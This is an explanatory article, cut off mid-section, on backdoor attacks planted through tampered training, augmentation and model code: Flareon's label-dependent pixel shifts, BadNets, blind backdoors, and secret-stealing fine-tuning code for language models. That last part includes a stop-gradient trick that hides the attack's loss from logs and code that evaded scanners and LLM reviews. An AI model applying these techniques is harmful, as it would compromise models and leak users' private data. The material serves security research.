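# Backdoors planted through data augmentation code in deep learning training

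## Training pipelines, data augmentation and backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one in an image classifier by changing a few lines of the function that randomly alters training images. The labels stay correct and the loss function doesn't change. *Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack of this kind that leaves nearly all of the ordinary training procedure unchanged.

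### One training step

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns one score for each possible class. Its weights, written $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. Training searches for weights that give small errors on a set of labelled images. The training pipeline is all the code between the stored images and the trained model. It loads the data, alters the images (data augmentation), runs the model, measures the error with a loss function and adjusts the weights with an optimiser.

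The pipeline repeats one short sequence many thousands of times:

1. The loader draws a batch of images $x$ with their labels $y$, for example 128 of each.
2. The augmentation code makes a random change to each image, such as a crop or a small rotation.
3. The model computes scores for the altered images.
4. The loss function compares the scores with the labels and returns a single number, the loss $\ell$.
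5. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise with each weight, and moves the weights a small step the other way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The altered images usually exist only in memory, for the length of one step. The files on disk never change.

For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. The scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ first become probabilities, and the loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class:

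$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y .$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, and the model gives a picture of a cat the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With the label "cat" the loss is $-\log 0.665 = 0.41$. With the label "bird" the same scores would give $-\log 0.090 = 2.41$.

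The gradient also differs. For the labelled class, the gradient with respect to the score is the probability minus one, which is $-0.335$ if the label is "cat" and $-0.910$ if it is "bird". An example the model gets wrong therefore changes the weights much more than one it gets right, and an example with a probability of 0.99 for the correct class barely changes them. Much of the explanation of backdoors below relies on this difference.

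The formula uses only the scores and the labels, so an image with a pattern added before it reaches the model goes through the same calculation as any other.

### Why training code alters images

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) describes augmentation as a way to teach a model invariances, such as that a mirrored car is still a car. Which changes are harmless depends on the data. Horizontal flips help on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because a mirrored digit is often not a digit.

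Augmentation improves accuracy enough that few people would give it up. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, a standard augmentation method raised a classifier's accuracy from 92.26% to 96.14%, halving its error rate.

People once chose the alterations by hand, but AutoAugment searches for them. Its recipe consists of pairs of image operations, in which each operation has a probability and a strength, and the pipeline picks one pair at random for every image in every batch. One pair found for photographs of house numbers shears the image sideways with probability 0.9 and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. The search trains small models with candidate recipes and uses the models' accuracy on held-out images as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. There are about $2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible recipes, and the search for CIFAR-10 took 5,000 GPU hours.

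*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) is much simpler than AutoAugment and does about as well. It draws $N$ operations from a list of 14, each with equal probability, and applies them all at the same strength $M$. These two numbers fully specify the method, and trying a handful of values for each is enough. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 96.1% accuracy with basic flips and crops, 97.3% with RandAugment and 97.4% with AutoAugment.

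Both methods help hide an attack, because someone who inspects a batch during training expects to see sheared, recoloured and partly blanked images. Qin and colleagues built their attack as one more distortion, applied after the others.

### Augmentations that also need the label

Flips, crops, rotations and colour changes need only the image. They rest on the assumption that the altered picture keeps its class, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, point out. Their own method drops that assumption. It blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

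$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j .$$

The proportion $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution. Before blending, each label is a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat image blended with a dog image gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". With the scores from the earlier example, the loss is the weighted sum $0.7 \times 0.41 + 0.3 \times 1.41 = 0.71$.

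*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces a rectangle in one image with the same region of another, instead of blending the images, and weights their labels by area. If part of a cat picture covers 40% of a dog picture, the label becomes "0.6 dog, 0.4 cat". The older method Cutout blanks a region and leaves the label unchanged.

Neither mixup nor CutMix requires a new loss function, because the cross-entropy loss in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, accepts either a class number or a list of class probabilities as the label. The two methods go in a slightly different place in the code from the library's other image transformations because, as PyTorch's *How to use CutMix and MixUp* explains, they take whole batches rather than single images.

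An augmentation function is not suspicious just because it receives labels. How it uses them is a better clue. Mixup and CutMix combine images and then compute a label that fits the result. In the attack by Qin and colleagues, the code uses the label to determine how to distort the image and leaves the label unchanged.

Benign augmentation also changes what a model learns, even when the loss stays the same. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example. The inputs are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, equally often, and the target is the square of the input. A model of the form $b + wx^2$ fits this perfectly with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Mixup blends pairs of inputs and their targets. Blending $-1$ and $1$ equally gives an input of 0 with a target of 1, although the correct target at 0 is 0. Across all pairs, the blended targets lie above the original curve on average,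 so training pushes $b$ upwards and the perfect fit is no longer the best solution. An attacker can use augmentation in the same way to change what a model learns without altering the stored data or the loss.

### Measuring a backdoor

Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class, the class that the attacker wants a triggered image to receive. Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

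$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) = y\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ now stands for the class with the highest score. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only images that do not belong to the target class anyway:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right].$$

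The condition after the bar, which excludes images of the target class $t$, matters most when an attack fails. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and a clean model classifies 95% of them correctly, spreads its errors evenly and does not react to the trigger. The model assigns 100 images to class $t$, 95 correctly and 5 by mistake. Its attack success rate is 10% without the condition and 0.6% (5 of 900) with it. The formula in *Flareon* omits the condition. For rates above 90%, the condition makes less than one percentage point of difference, provided that triggered images of the target class are still classified as $t$.

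An attacker wants both numbers high. Users check clean accuracy before deploying a model, so a low value would expose the attack.

### A patch with changed labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that set the pattern for later work. A user pays someone else to train a model and accepts the result if it does well on images the user has held back. The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a small patch to each copy, changes its label to the one the attack calls for, and trains on the originals and copies together.

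The first test used handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. In one version, the network was trained to read every triggered digit as the next one up. The honestly trained network misread 0.50% of ordinary digits and the backdoored network 0.48%, so a check on held-back images would have slightly favoured the backdoored network. On triggered digits, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's intended answer only 0.56% of the time.

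The second test used photographs of American traffic signs and triggers the size of a sticky note. With each of three stickers, the backdoored detectors misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

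The model learns the patch because only the patch separates a poisoned image from ordinary ones. For example, a 7 with a bright pixel is labeled 8, but its shape matches thousands of ordinary sevens. The loss on this image stays large while the model relies on shape, so each such example produces large weight updates until the model responds to the pixel.

The changed labels are also the attack's weak point, because anyone who looks at the images can tell that the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues found such images with little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss, 100 of which carried a patch and a false label. About 20 of the attacker's images were among the 300 with the highest loss, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

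### Keeping the labels correct

A clean-label attack leaves every training example with its correct label. Turner and colleagues use the term "label-consistent" for attacks in which every image the attacker adds looks correctly labelled to a person.

A backdoor attack barely works if it puts the patch only on images that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of one class at a time, and the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. If the model already gives a picture of a bird a probability of 0.99 for "bird" because of its wings and beak, the gradient is tiny, so training does little to make the model use the patch as well.

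The attack makes the ordinary features of a bird picture, such as the wings and beak, less useful for classifying it. The attacker changes the pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximise the loss of a separately trained classifier. A person still sees a bird. The attacker then adds the patch and keeps the label "bird". The ordinary features now point to the wrong class, so the loss is high and the patch is the only reliable clue that all these images share. With only 75 such images, 1.5% of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. A second method, which uses a generative model to blend the picture part of the way towards another class, also worked but less well.

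Two further measurements support this account of the mechanism:

- Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on the altered images during training, once with the patch and once without. With the patch it fell as it does for normal images. Without the patch it stayed high to the end, so the model had not learned to recognise these pictures by their content.
- When they altered and patched every image of the target class, the model failed on that whole class as soon as the patch was missing.

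Adding a little random noise to the patched training images made the attack stronger, but heavy noise made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on patched images with no other content learns to use the patch only when there is nothing else to go by, so it ignores the patch in the images the attacker later wants misclassified, which have plenty of content.

Augmentation can weaken or strengthen such an attack. Random crops and flips can cut off or move a patch in one corner, and they made the one-corner trigger almost useless. When Turner and colleagues put the patch in all four corners, augmentation raised the attack success rate. They conjecture that augmented images are harder to classify, which makes the model rely more on the patch. If this is right, an attacker who controls the augmentation code has an advantage over one who can only add images to the dataset,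 because the code can apply the trigger after the crops and flips. The trigger then stays intact, and the images are still harder to classify. These results come from one small network design on one dataset. The attack still worked, though less well, when Turner and colleagues prepared the images with a different kind of network and different data.

### Where a trigger sends an image

Backdoors also differ in how much the attacker can choose after training. Here, $\pi(y)$ denotes the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to a triggered image of class $y$.

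In the simplest design, $\pi(y) = t$ for every $y$, so the single trigger makes the model assign the same label, such as 7, to any input that carries it. An attacker who later wants the label 4 has to plant another backdoor.

A fixed mapping assigns each class its own target class, most often the next one in the list, so that $\pi(y) = (y + 1) \bmod |C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes and the numbering starts at 0. In the digit attack from *BadNets*, which uses this mapping, a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 9 as a 0. The literature calls this attack "all-to-all", which is a little misleading because each class maps to only one other. The attack still uses a single trigger, and the attacker still can't change the targets after training.

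An any-to-any backdoor has one trigger for each class, which makes the network classify any image as that class. With ten digits there are ten triggers, and an attacker who wants a 3 to be read as a 7 applies the trigger for 7. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different false one, but they trained a separate network for each. An any-to-any backdoor puts all 90 into one network. Qin and colleagues claim to be the first to achieve this, and the attack success rate they report for a model is an overall figure across all possible target classes.

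## Tampering with training code compared with tampering with data

The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* ran the whole training process and chose which model to hand over. An attacker who tampers with training code controls much less, because the victim runs the code later, on their own computers and with their own data, and the attacker can't observe the run.

### What the attacker can change and what they know

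Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call this attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never observes the training data, the running code or the trained model. The attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, not the architecture, the optimiser or the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size). The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and which architectures the victim might use. For instance, they need to know whether the photographs show the Arctic, where a white pixel would make a poor trigger. They don't know the actual photographs, the hyperparameters or the final weights.

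Qin and colleagues assume an even weaker attacker, who can insert code only into the augmentation step and knows nothing in advance about the victim's dataset, architecture, optimiser or hyperparameters.

Tampered training code has access to much more than the attacker who wrote it. During training, an altered loss function receives the model, the current images and their labels, and it can compute gradients. Only the optimiser applies gradients to the weights, so the loss function can influence the model only through the loss it returns. An augmentation function receives less, usually the images and sometimes the labels. In both cases, the attacker has to write code that works on values they will never see.

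*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) considers an attacker who adds a few poisoned examples to the training data of a model trained on computer programs, and controls nothing else. These examples have to survive the victim's filtering, so a poisoned program must still compile and do what it did before. An attacker who tampers with the training code avoids that problem by creating triggered inputs in memory, after any filtering.

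An attacker can also edit the finished weights, as Kurita and colleagues (2020) did in work cited by Qin and colleagues. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) instead changed the architecture of language models, which is the structure of their calculations. Servers often process requests from several users in one batch. When one request contained the trigger, the added operations could copy another user's output to the attacker or replace it. Küchler and colleagues also describe an attack by Clifford and colleagues (2024) on the compiler, the program that turns a finished model into instructions for particular hardware.

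| What the attacker alters | When the change takes effect | What can stay clean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | During training | All code | *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* |
| Training code | During training | Stored data and labels | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| Finished weights | After training | Training data and training code | Kurita and colleagues |
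| Architecture | When the model runs | Training data and weights | Küchler and colleagues |
| Compiler | When the user compiles the model | Everything up to the finished model | Clifford and colleagues |

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't require a malicious compiler. The attacker prepares a model that behaves normally until the user compiles it. Compilation causes tiny numerical deviations that activate the backdoor. The attack success rate was 100% in tests with six models and three compilers.

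### The blind backdoor attack

The altered code of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first computes the ordinary loss on the batch. It then makes a triggered copy $T(x)$ of an image, gives the copy the label $\pi(y)$ that the attacker wants, runs the model on it and computes a second loss. If $\ell(x, y)$ is the loss on image $x$ with label $y$, the function returns

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\, \ell(x, y) + \alpha_1\, \ell(T(x), \pi(y)) + \alpha_2\, \ell_{\text{ev}} .$$

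The last term is optional and penalises the signs a particular backdoor detector checks for. The rest of the training step proceeds as usual, and the victim's optimiser builds the backdoor into the weights. This is not a clean-label attack, because the triggered copies carry false labels in memory even though the labels on disk stay correct.

Many image models contain normalisation layers, which rescale values using the mean and variance of the current batch. A batch in which every image has the same label can distort these statistics, so the code adds the trigger to only some of the images when it computes the second loss.

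The coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are harder to get right. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its proper task. Someone who controls the training can try several values. A blind attacker can't, and the best values depend on the data and the model. Their code therefore computes the coefficients during training with the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a method for training one model on several conflicting goals. With two losses whose gradients are $g_0$ and $g_1$, it looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length:

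$$\min_{\alpha_0,\, \alpha_1} \left\| \alpha_0 g_0 + \alpha_1 g_1 \right\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1 \text{ and } \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0 .$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the ordinary loss has the gradient $g_0 = (2, 0)$ while the backdoor loss has $g_1 = (-1, 1)$. The gradients have opposite signs for the first weight. With equal coefficients, the average gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against it lowers the ordinary loss by about $1.0\,\eta$ but doesn't change the backdoor loss, because $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0$. MGDA instead gives $\alpha_0 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.6$, so the weighted average is $(0.2, 0.6)$, and a step of size $\eta$ against it lowers both losses by about $0.4\,\eta$. The attacker doesn't need to know either gradient in advance.

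### What the blind attack achieved

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four kinds of task. ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, of which "hen" was the target. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a model without the backdoor and the second is for a model with it.

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
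| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine pixels | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern for "add" | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% → 95% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern for "multiply" | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
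| Judging film reviews | A name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on new data. The attack code drew green and yellow rectangles on training images to stand in for the toy, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then photographed the real toy in a zoo.

The model for two-digit numbers has two backdoors. One trigger makes it output the sum of the digits and the other makes it output their product, so an image of 73 gives 10 or 21. The clean model already scores 10% on addition because a one-digit number is its own digit sum.

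In the film review test, the attacker doesn't have to change the input after training. Any review that mentions the director Ed Wood comes out as positive, whoever wrote it. The starting rate of 53% is high, presumably because about half the reviews are positive anyway and the measure doesn't exclude them.

The face-counting model also identifies four particular people when one pixel is switched off. This attack is "blind" only in a loose sense, because its code has to determine who is in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read the image's metadata or run its own classifier. In the experiment, they picked four people who each appeared in more than 90 images, which a real attacker without access to the data could not do.

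The benefit of MGDA looks modest. On the two-digit numbers, clean accuracy was 96.04% with MGDA and 94.48% with three equal fixed coefficients. Each backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time with MGDA and 93% to 94% of the time with fixed coefficients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that clean accuracy improved by at least 3%, but the gain in these figures is 1.6 percentage points. Fixed coefficients would have worked nearly as well for an attacker here, though the attacker could not have known that beforehand.

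### What the attack costs

An ordinary training step has one forward pass, in which the model computes its scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Qin and colleagues object that the blind attack doubles the number of passes. This slows training, and an experienced user could notice it with a profiler, a tool that records how long each part of a program takes.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give a higher count for a step in which the attack runs in full. The attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to the usual one of each. The additional backward passes serve only to find the coefficients. If the code reuses coefficients from an earlier step, the attack adds only the forward pass, but the single backward pass then has to cover both sets of images.

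The code can also attack less often. When a model was trained from scratch on ImageNet, the code began attacking only once the loss had fallen below 2, after the second cut in the learning rate, so it didn't attack during about the first 60 of 90 epochs (passes through the dataset). If the attacker can't guess a suitable threshold for another training run, the code can track the slope of the loss instead and start when the loss curve flattens.

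A reduced version of the attack, used on the film reviews, replaced half the examples in one of every ten batches. By the count above, ten batches then need at most 11 forward and 12 backward passes instead of 10 of each. Clean accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2% with this version and from 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack.

"Double" is therefore roughly right for an attacked step but much too high for a whole run of the reduced attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that time and memory depend so heavily on the hardware and batch size that a user would need a known baseline to notice anything. That is true of total running time. Extra passes are harder to attribute to hardware or batch size, but to count them the user has to profile a step in which the attack is active.

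### Later attacks through training and model code

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, altered the loss function to reveal whose data a model had trained on, which matters if, for example, the training set consists of patient records. For every training image, their code generates an image of random noise, seeded with a number computed from the original, and trains the model on both. The model memorises the noise images. An attacker who has a candidate image can later generate its noise image and send it to the model. A very low loss means the candidate was in the training set.

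With an altered loss alone, the attack identified 52.07% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it made the models clearly less accurate. The mixture of noise and real images caused this by distorting the statistics in the normalisation layers. Chen and Pattabiraman then also changed the model's structure so that noise images went through separate normalisation layers. The share of training images identified rose to an average of 99.99% over five datasets, compared with 13.01% for a standard attack on untampered models, and accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. Standard privacy tests gave almost the same result for tampered and untampered models, because they query the model with the original images, not the noise.

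The malicious lines can also be in a package that the training code imports. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) shows that any package a Python program imports can overwrite variables and functions in other packages, since they all share the same memory. In a harmless demonstration, an unrelated package changed PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0. The paper counts 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, a popular library for language models. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) considers compromised libraries that manipulate the random numbers used in training.

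In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attacked the runtime, the software that carries out the model's calculations. Their malicious extension changes gradients after the backward pass and before the optimiser uses them. An accomplice first adds a poisoned image with a faint hidden signal to the training data. When the extension detects the signal, it enlarges the image's gradient and replays it in later steps. A single poisoned image gave an attack success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attack goes beyond tampering with training code because it also needs access to the data.

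Rahaman and colleagues claim that earlier attackers, including the blind attacker, can't react to the live state of training. The blind attacker can't, but the attack code can, because it computes its coefficients from current gradients and can use the loss to time the start of the attack. The extension adds the ability to change the gradients directly.

### Stealing secrets during local fine-tuning

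Companies often fine-tune language models on their own machines to keep private data in-house. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't protect the data if the model comes with malicious code. Many published models include their own Python files, which the user has to allow to run. Li and colleagues found such files in nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. One way to spread malicious code, described in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), is to copy a harmless model, alter its code and upload it as an improved version.

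The attacker wants exact strings, such as passwords for online services or phone numbers. The attack has four steps:

1. During fine-tuning, the code searches each batch for patterns typical of secrets, such as a word like "key" close to an equals sign.
2. For each secret it finds, it creates another training example. The question contains an identification number that the attacker can work out later, and the answer contains the secret and a check code computed from it.
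3. It trains the model on these examples repeatedly, alongside the victim's data.
4. Once the victim has put the model online, the attacker asks it for one identification number after another and uses the check codes to separate real secrets from invented ones.

The loss on the new examples would normally show up in the training log. To hide it, the code returns

$$\ell_{\text{return}} = \ell_{\text{main}} + \left(\ell_{\text{extra}} - \operatorname{sg}(\ell_{\text{extra}})\right),$$

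where $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) leaves a value unchanged but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. If the ordinary loss is 1.20 and the extra loss is 3.50, the log shows $1.20 + (3.50 - 3.50) = 1.20$. The gradient still includes the extra loss, because only the subtracted copy counts as a constant. The returned value in the blind attack, by contrast, includes the backdoor loss. The trick hides only the direct contribution, since the altered weights can still affect the ordinary loss in later steps. In the experiments the reported curve stayed close to that of normal fine-tuning.

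The main tests used a Llama model with 3 billion weights and three tasks. Public datasets contain few real secrets, so Li and colleagues inserted artificial ones, which made up about 0.37% of the text. The attacker recovered 98.38% of them exactly after fine-tuning for code generation, 100% for medical questions and 99.08% for email summaries. Scores on the intended tasks were 1.0% to 2.9% lower than after clean fine-tuning. With three larger models, recovery stayed above 98%, and scores ranged from 1.8% higher to 6.0% lower. An earlier attack that relies on poisoned weights recovered none of the secrets.

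The attack depends on training on each secret repeatedly and on how much the model can store. In one test, recovery fell from 99.75% to zero when the code trained on each secret only once. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, recovery fell to 66.92% for the model with 3 billion weights and 84.79% for one with 8 billion.

Artificial secrets may be easier to find than real ones, so Li and colleagues tested the search step separately on naturally occurring sensitive text in company emails. The search step found 98.88% of this text, and 84.12% of the passages it selected were sensitive. They did not test recovery on these passages, so the evidence for the whole attack comes from artificial secrets.

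Differentially private training, which limits and obscures the influence of individual examples, reduced recovery to zero. It also erased more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues argue that malicious model code could disable this protection.

### Four requirements for staying hidden

Qin and colleagues list what an attack through an open-source library must achieve to escape notice during training:

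- **No visible tampering.** The images and labels pass human inspection, and the forward and backward passes, the optimiser and the hyperparameters stay unchanged.
- **Little overhead.** The attack needs little computation and memory, and ideally no additional passes through the model.
- **Preserved accuracy.** The model still does well on ordinary inputs.
- **Success in unknown setups.** The attack works with whatever data, architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters the user chooses.

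They present all four as necessary, but the evidence from other attacks suggests that some are only helpful.

Visible tampering can expose an attacker only if somebody looks for it. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using outside code without reading it. Such users are unlikely to notice false labels in memory. The maintainers of a popular library are more likely to read a proposed change, but code that looks ordinary may still get past them. Li and colleagues tested their complete attack code with four automatic code scanners and 30 reviews by language models. The scanners raised no alerts and none of the reviews identified the attack, although they acknowledge that a person who traced the data through the code might.

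Low overhead matters even less against many victims, because they have never run a clean version of the code and have nothing to compare it with. The secret-stealing code made fine-tuning 13.8% slower and used 134 megabytes more memory. A company that trains the same model every week could compare these figures with those from earlier runs.

An attacker generally needs to keep the model's accuracy close to what the victim expects. A victim would notice a drop of 0.4 percentage points, as in the face-counting test, only by comparing the model with a clean one trained in the same way.

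An attacker who hopes to reach many users through a public library needs code that works in unknown setups, while one who targets a single company and knows its setup can tune the attack to it. Code can also adapt while it runs, as the blind attack does with its coefficients, so the attacker doesn't need fixed settings that suit every victim. A library with thousands of users also gives the attacker many chances, so an attack that fails in most setups may still be worthwhile.

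All four requirements concern training. An attacker usually also has to get an input containing the trigger to the finished model, and a conspicuous trigger can then reveal the attack, however well the code was hidden. Qin and colleagues address this separately, using triggers that they say shift parts of the image too slightly for people to notice.

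## How a label-dependent image distortion plants a backdoor

Flareon (Qin et al., preprint December 2022; published in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data*, December 2025) adds one step between the ordinary data augmentation and the model. The step shifts the pixels of an image slightly, and the image's correct label determines how. The dog pictures that the code alters all get the same distortion, the altered cat pictures all get another, and so on for each class. Training then uses the usual labels and loss. Afterward, each distortion works as a trigger. To make the model classify a photograph of a cat as a dog, an attacker applies the dog distortion to it.

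### The altered training step

Each distortion comes from a displacement field, a table of how far and in which direction to move each pixel. Write $a(x)$ for an image after the ordinary augmentation, $T_c$ for the distortion with the field of class $c$, and $\rho$ for the share of each batch that the code distorts. Training then searches for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\rho)\,\ell\big(a(x),\, y\big) + \rho\,\ell\big(T_y(a(x)),\, y\big)\right],$$

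where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training images and the random choices of the augmentation code. The blind attack of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov has a similar second term, but with a false label. Here the second term contains the correct label $y$ twice, once to choose the distortion and once as the label, and the attack consists of this double use. The code never computes the two terms separately. Distorted and undistorted images go through the model in the same batch, so the step needs no additional pass.

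Qin and colleagues use batches of 128 images and set $\rho$ to 80%. On CIFAR-10 the code distorts 102 images in each batch, applying each of the ten fields to about ten of them. In one epoch it distorts about 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. It makes a new selection for every batch, so over a long training run nearly every image appears both distorted and undistorted. An attacker who tampered with stored data could hardly alter so much of it unnoticed. Turner and colleagues, who worked under that restriction, tried to plant a backdoor by altering only 75 images.

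A field for a CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 2 = 2{,}048$ numbers, a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel. All ten fields take up about 80 kilobytes. The total grows with the number of classes and the size of the images, so fields for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, would take up about 400 megabytes unless the code regenerated each field when needed.

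### Shifts of at most half a pixel

The code doesn't push pixels to new places. For each pixel of the new image, it works out a position in the old image and reads the brightness there. PyTorch has a standard function for this, which people also use for ordinary rotations and other geometric changes. In the notation of this function, the distortion is

$$T_c(x) = \text{sample}\left(x,\; G + \tfrac{1}{H}\,\tau_c\right).$$

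$G$ lists every pixel's own position, $H$ is the height of a square image in pixels, and $\tau_c$ is the displacement field for class $c$, with values between $-1$ and $1$. When $\tau_c = 0$, the image is unchanged. The formula in *Flareon* omits $G$, although the overview diagram includes it. As printed, the formula would sample every pixel from a tiny area at the centre of the image and return an almost uniform square.

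How far does $1/H$ move a pixel? As PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, the documentation page for the function, explains, positions run from $-1$ at one side of the image to $1$ at the other, whatever the image's size. If these two values mark the outer edges, each of 32 pixels is $2/32$ wide, and a shift of $1/32$ is exactly half a pixel. The function can also place $-1$ and $1$ at the centres of the outermost pixels. Neighbouring pixels are then $2/31$ apart, and the same shift is

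$$\frac{1/32}{2/31} = \frac{31}{64} \approx 0.48 \text{ pixels}.$$

The limit is therefore about half a pixel in each direction, even in larger images, where half a pixel is a smaller fraction of the whole.

A position between pixels has no brightness of its own, so the function averages the four nearest pixels, and nearer ones count for more. Suppose a pixel has the displacement $(0.6, -0.4)$. With 32 pixels between the outer edges, its new value comes from a point 0.3 pixels to the right and 0.2 pixels up. Its own brightness is 100, and its neighbours have 140 (right), 80 (above) and 120 (above right). The weights are products of the horizontal and vertical shares:

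$$0.7 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 100 + 0.3 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 140 + 0.7 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 80 + 0.3 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 120 = 108.$$

The pixel becomes slightly brighter. If all four pixels had a brightness of 100, the result would also be 100, so the distortion leaves a clear sky unchanged but alters fur, leaves and outlines.

### How the code chooses the fields

Each value in a field starts as a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\beta, \beta)$, and the displacement value is $2U - 1$. The same family of distributions supplies the blending proportion in mixup, so a call to it would not look odd in augmentation code. For $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ the variance is $ab / \big((a+b)^2(a+b+1)\big)$. With $a = b = \beta$ this gives

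$$\operatorname{Var}(U) = \frac{\beta^2}{4\beta^2(2\beta+1)} = \frac{1}{4(2\beta+1)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(2U-1) = 4\operatorname{Var}(U) = \frac{1}{2\beta+1}.$$

Thus $\beta$ controls how strong the distortion typically is, but not its maximum. For $\beta = 1$, every value between $-1$ and $1$ is equally likely, so the variance is $1/3$ and the standard deviation is 0.58, or 0.29 pixels. For $\beta = 2$, the usual setting of Qin and colleagues, the variance is $1/5$ and the standard deviation is 0.22 pixels. For $\beta = 4$, the standard deviation is 0.17 pixels. As $\beta$ grows, the values concentrate near zero and the distortion disappears. A weaker distortion is harder to see but also harder for the model to learn, so an attacker has to balance the risk of being detected against the risk that the backdoor fails.

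The code doesn't need to coordinate the fields, because two tables of 2,048 independent random values are almost certain to be very different. The correlation between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. To produce the triggers later, the attacker needs only the tables or the random seed from which the code generates them. The code can take the image size and the number of classes from the victim's data, so the attacker can write it without knowing the dataset.

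### What a field leaves behind in an image

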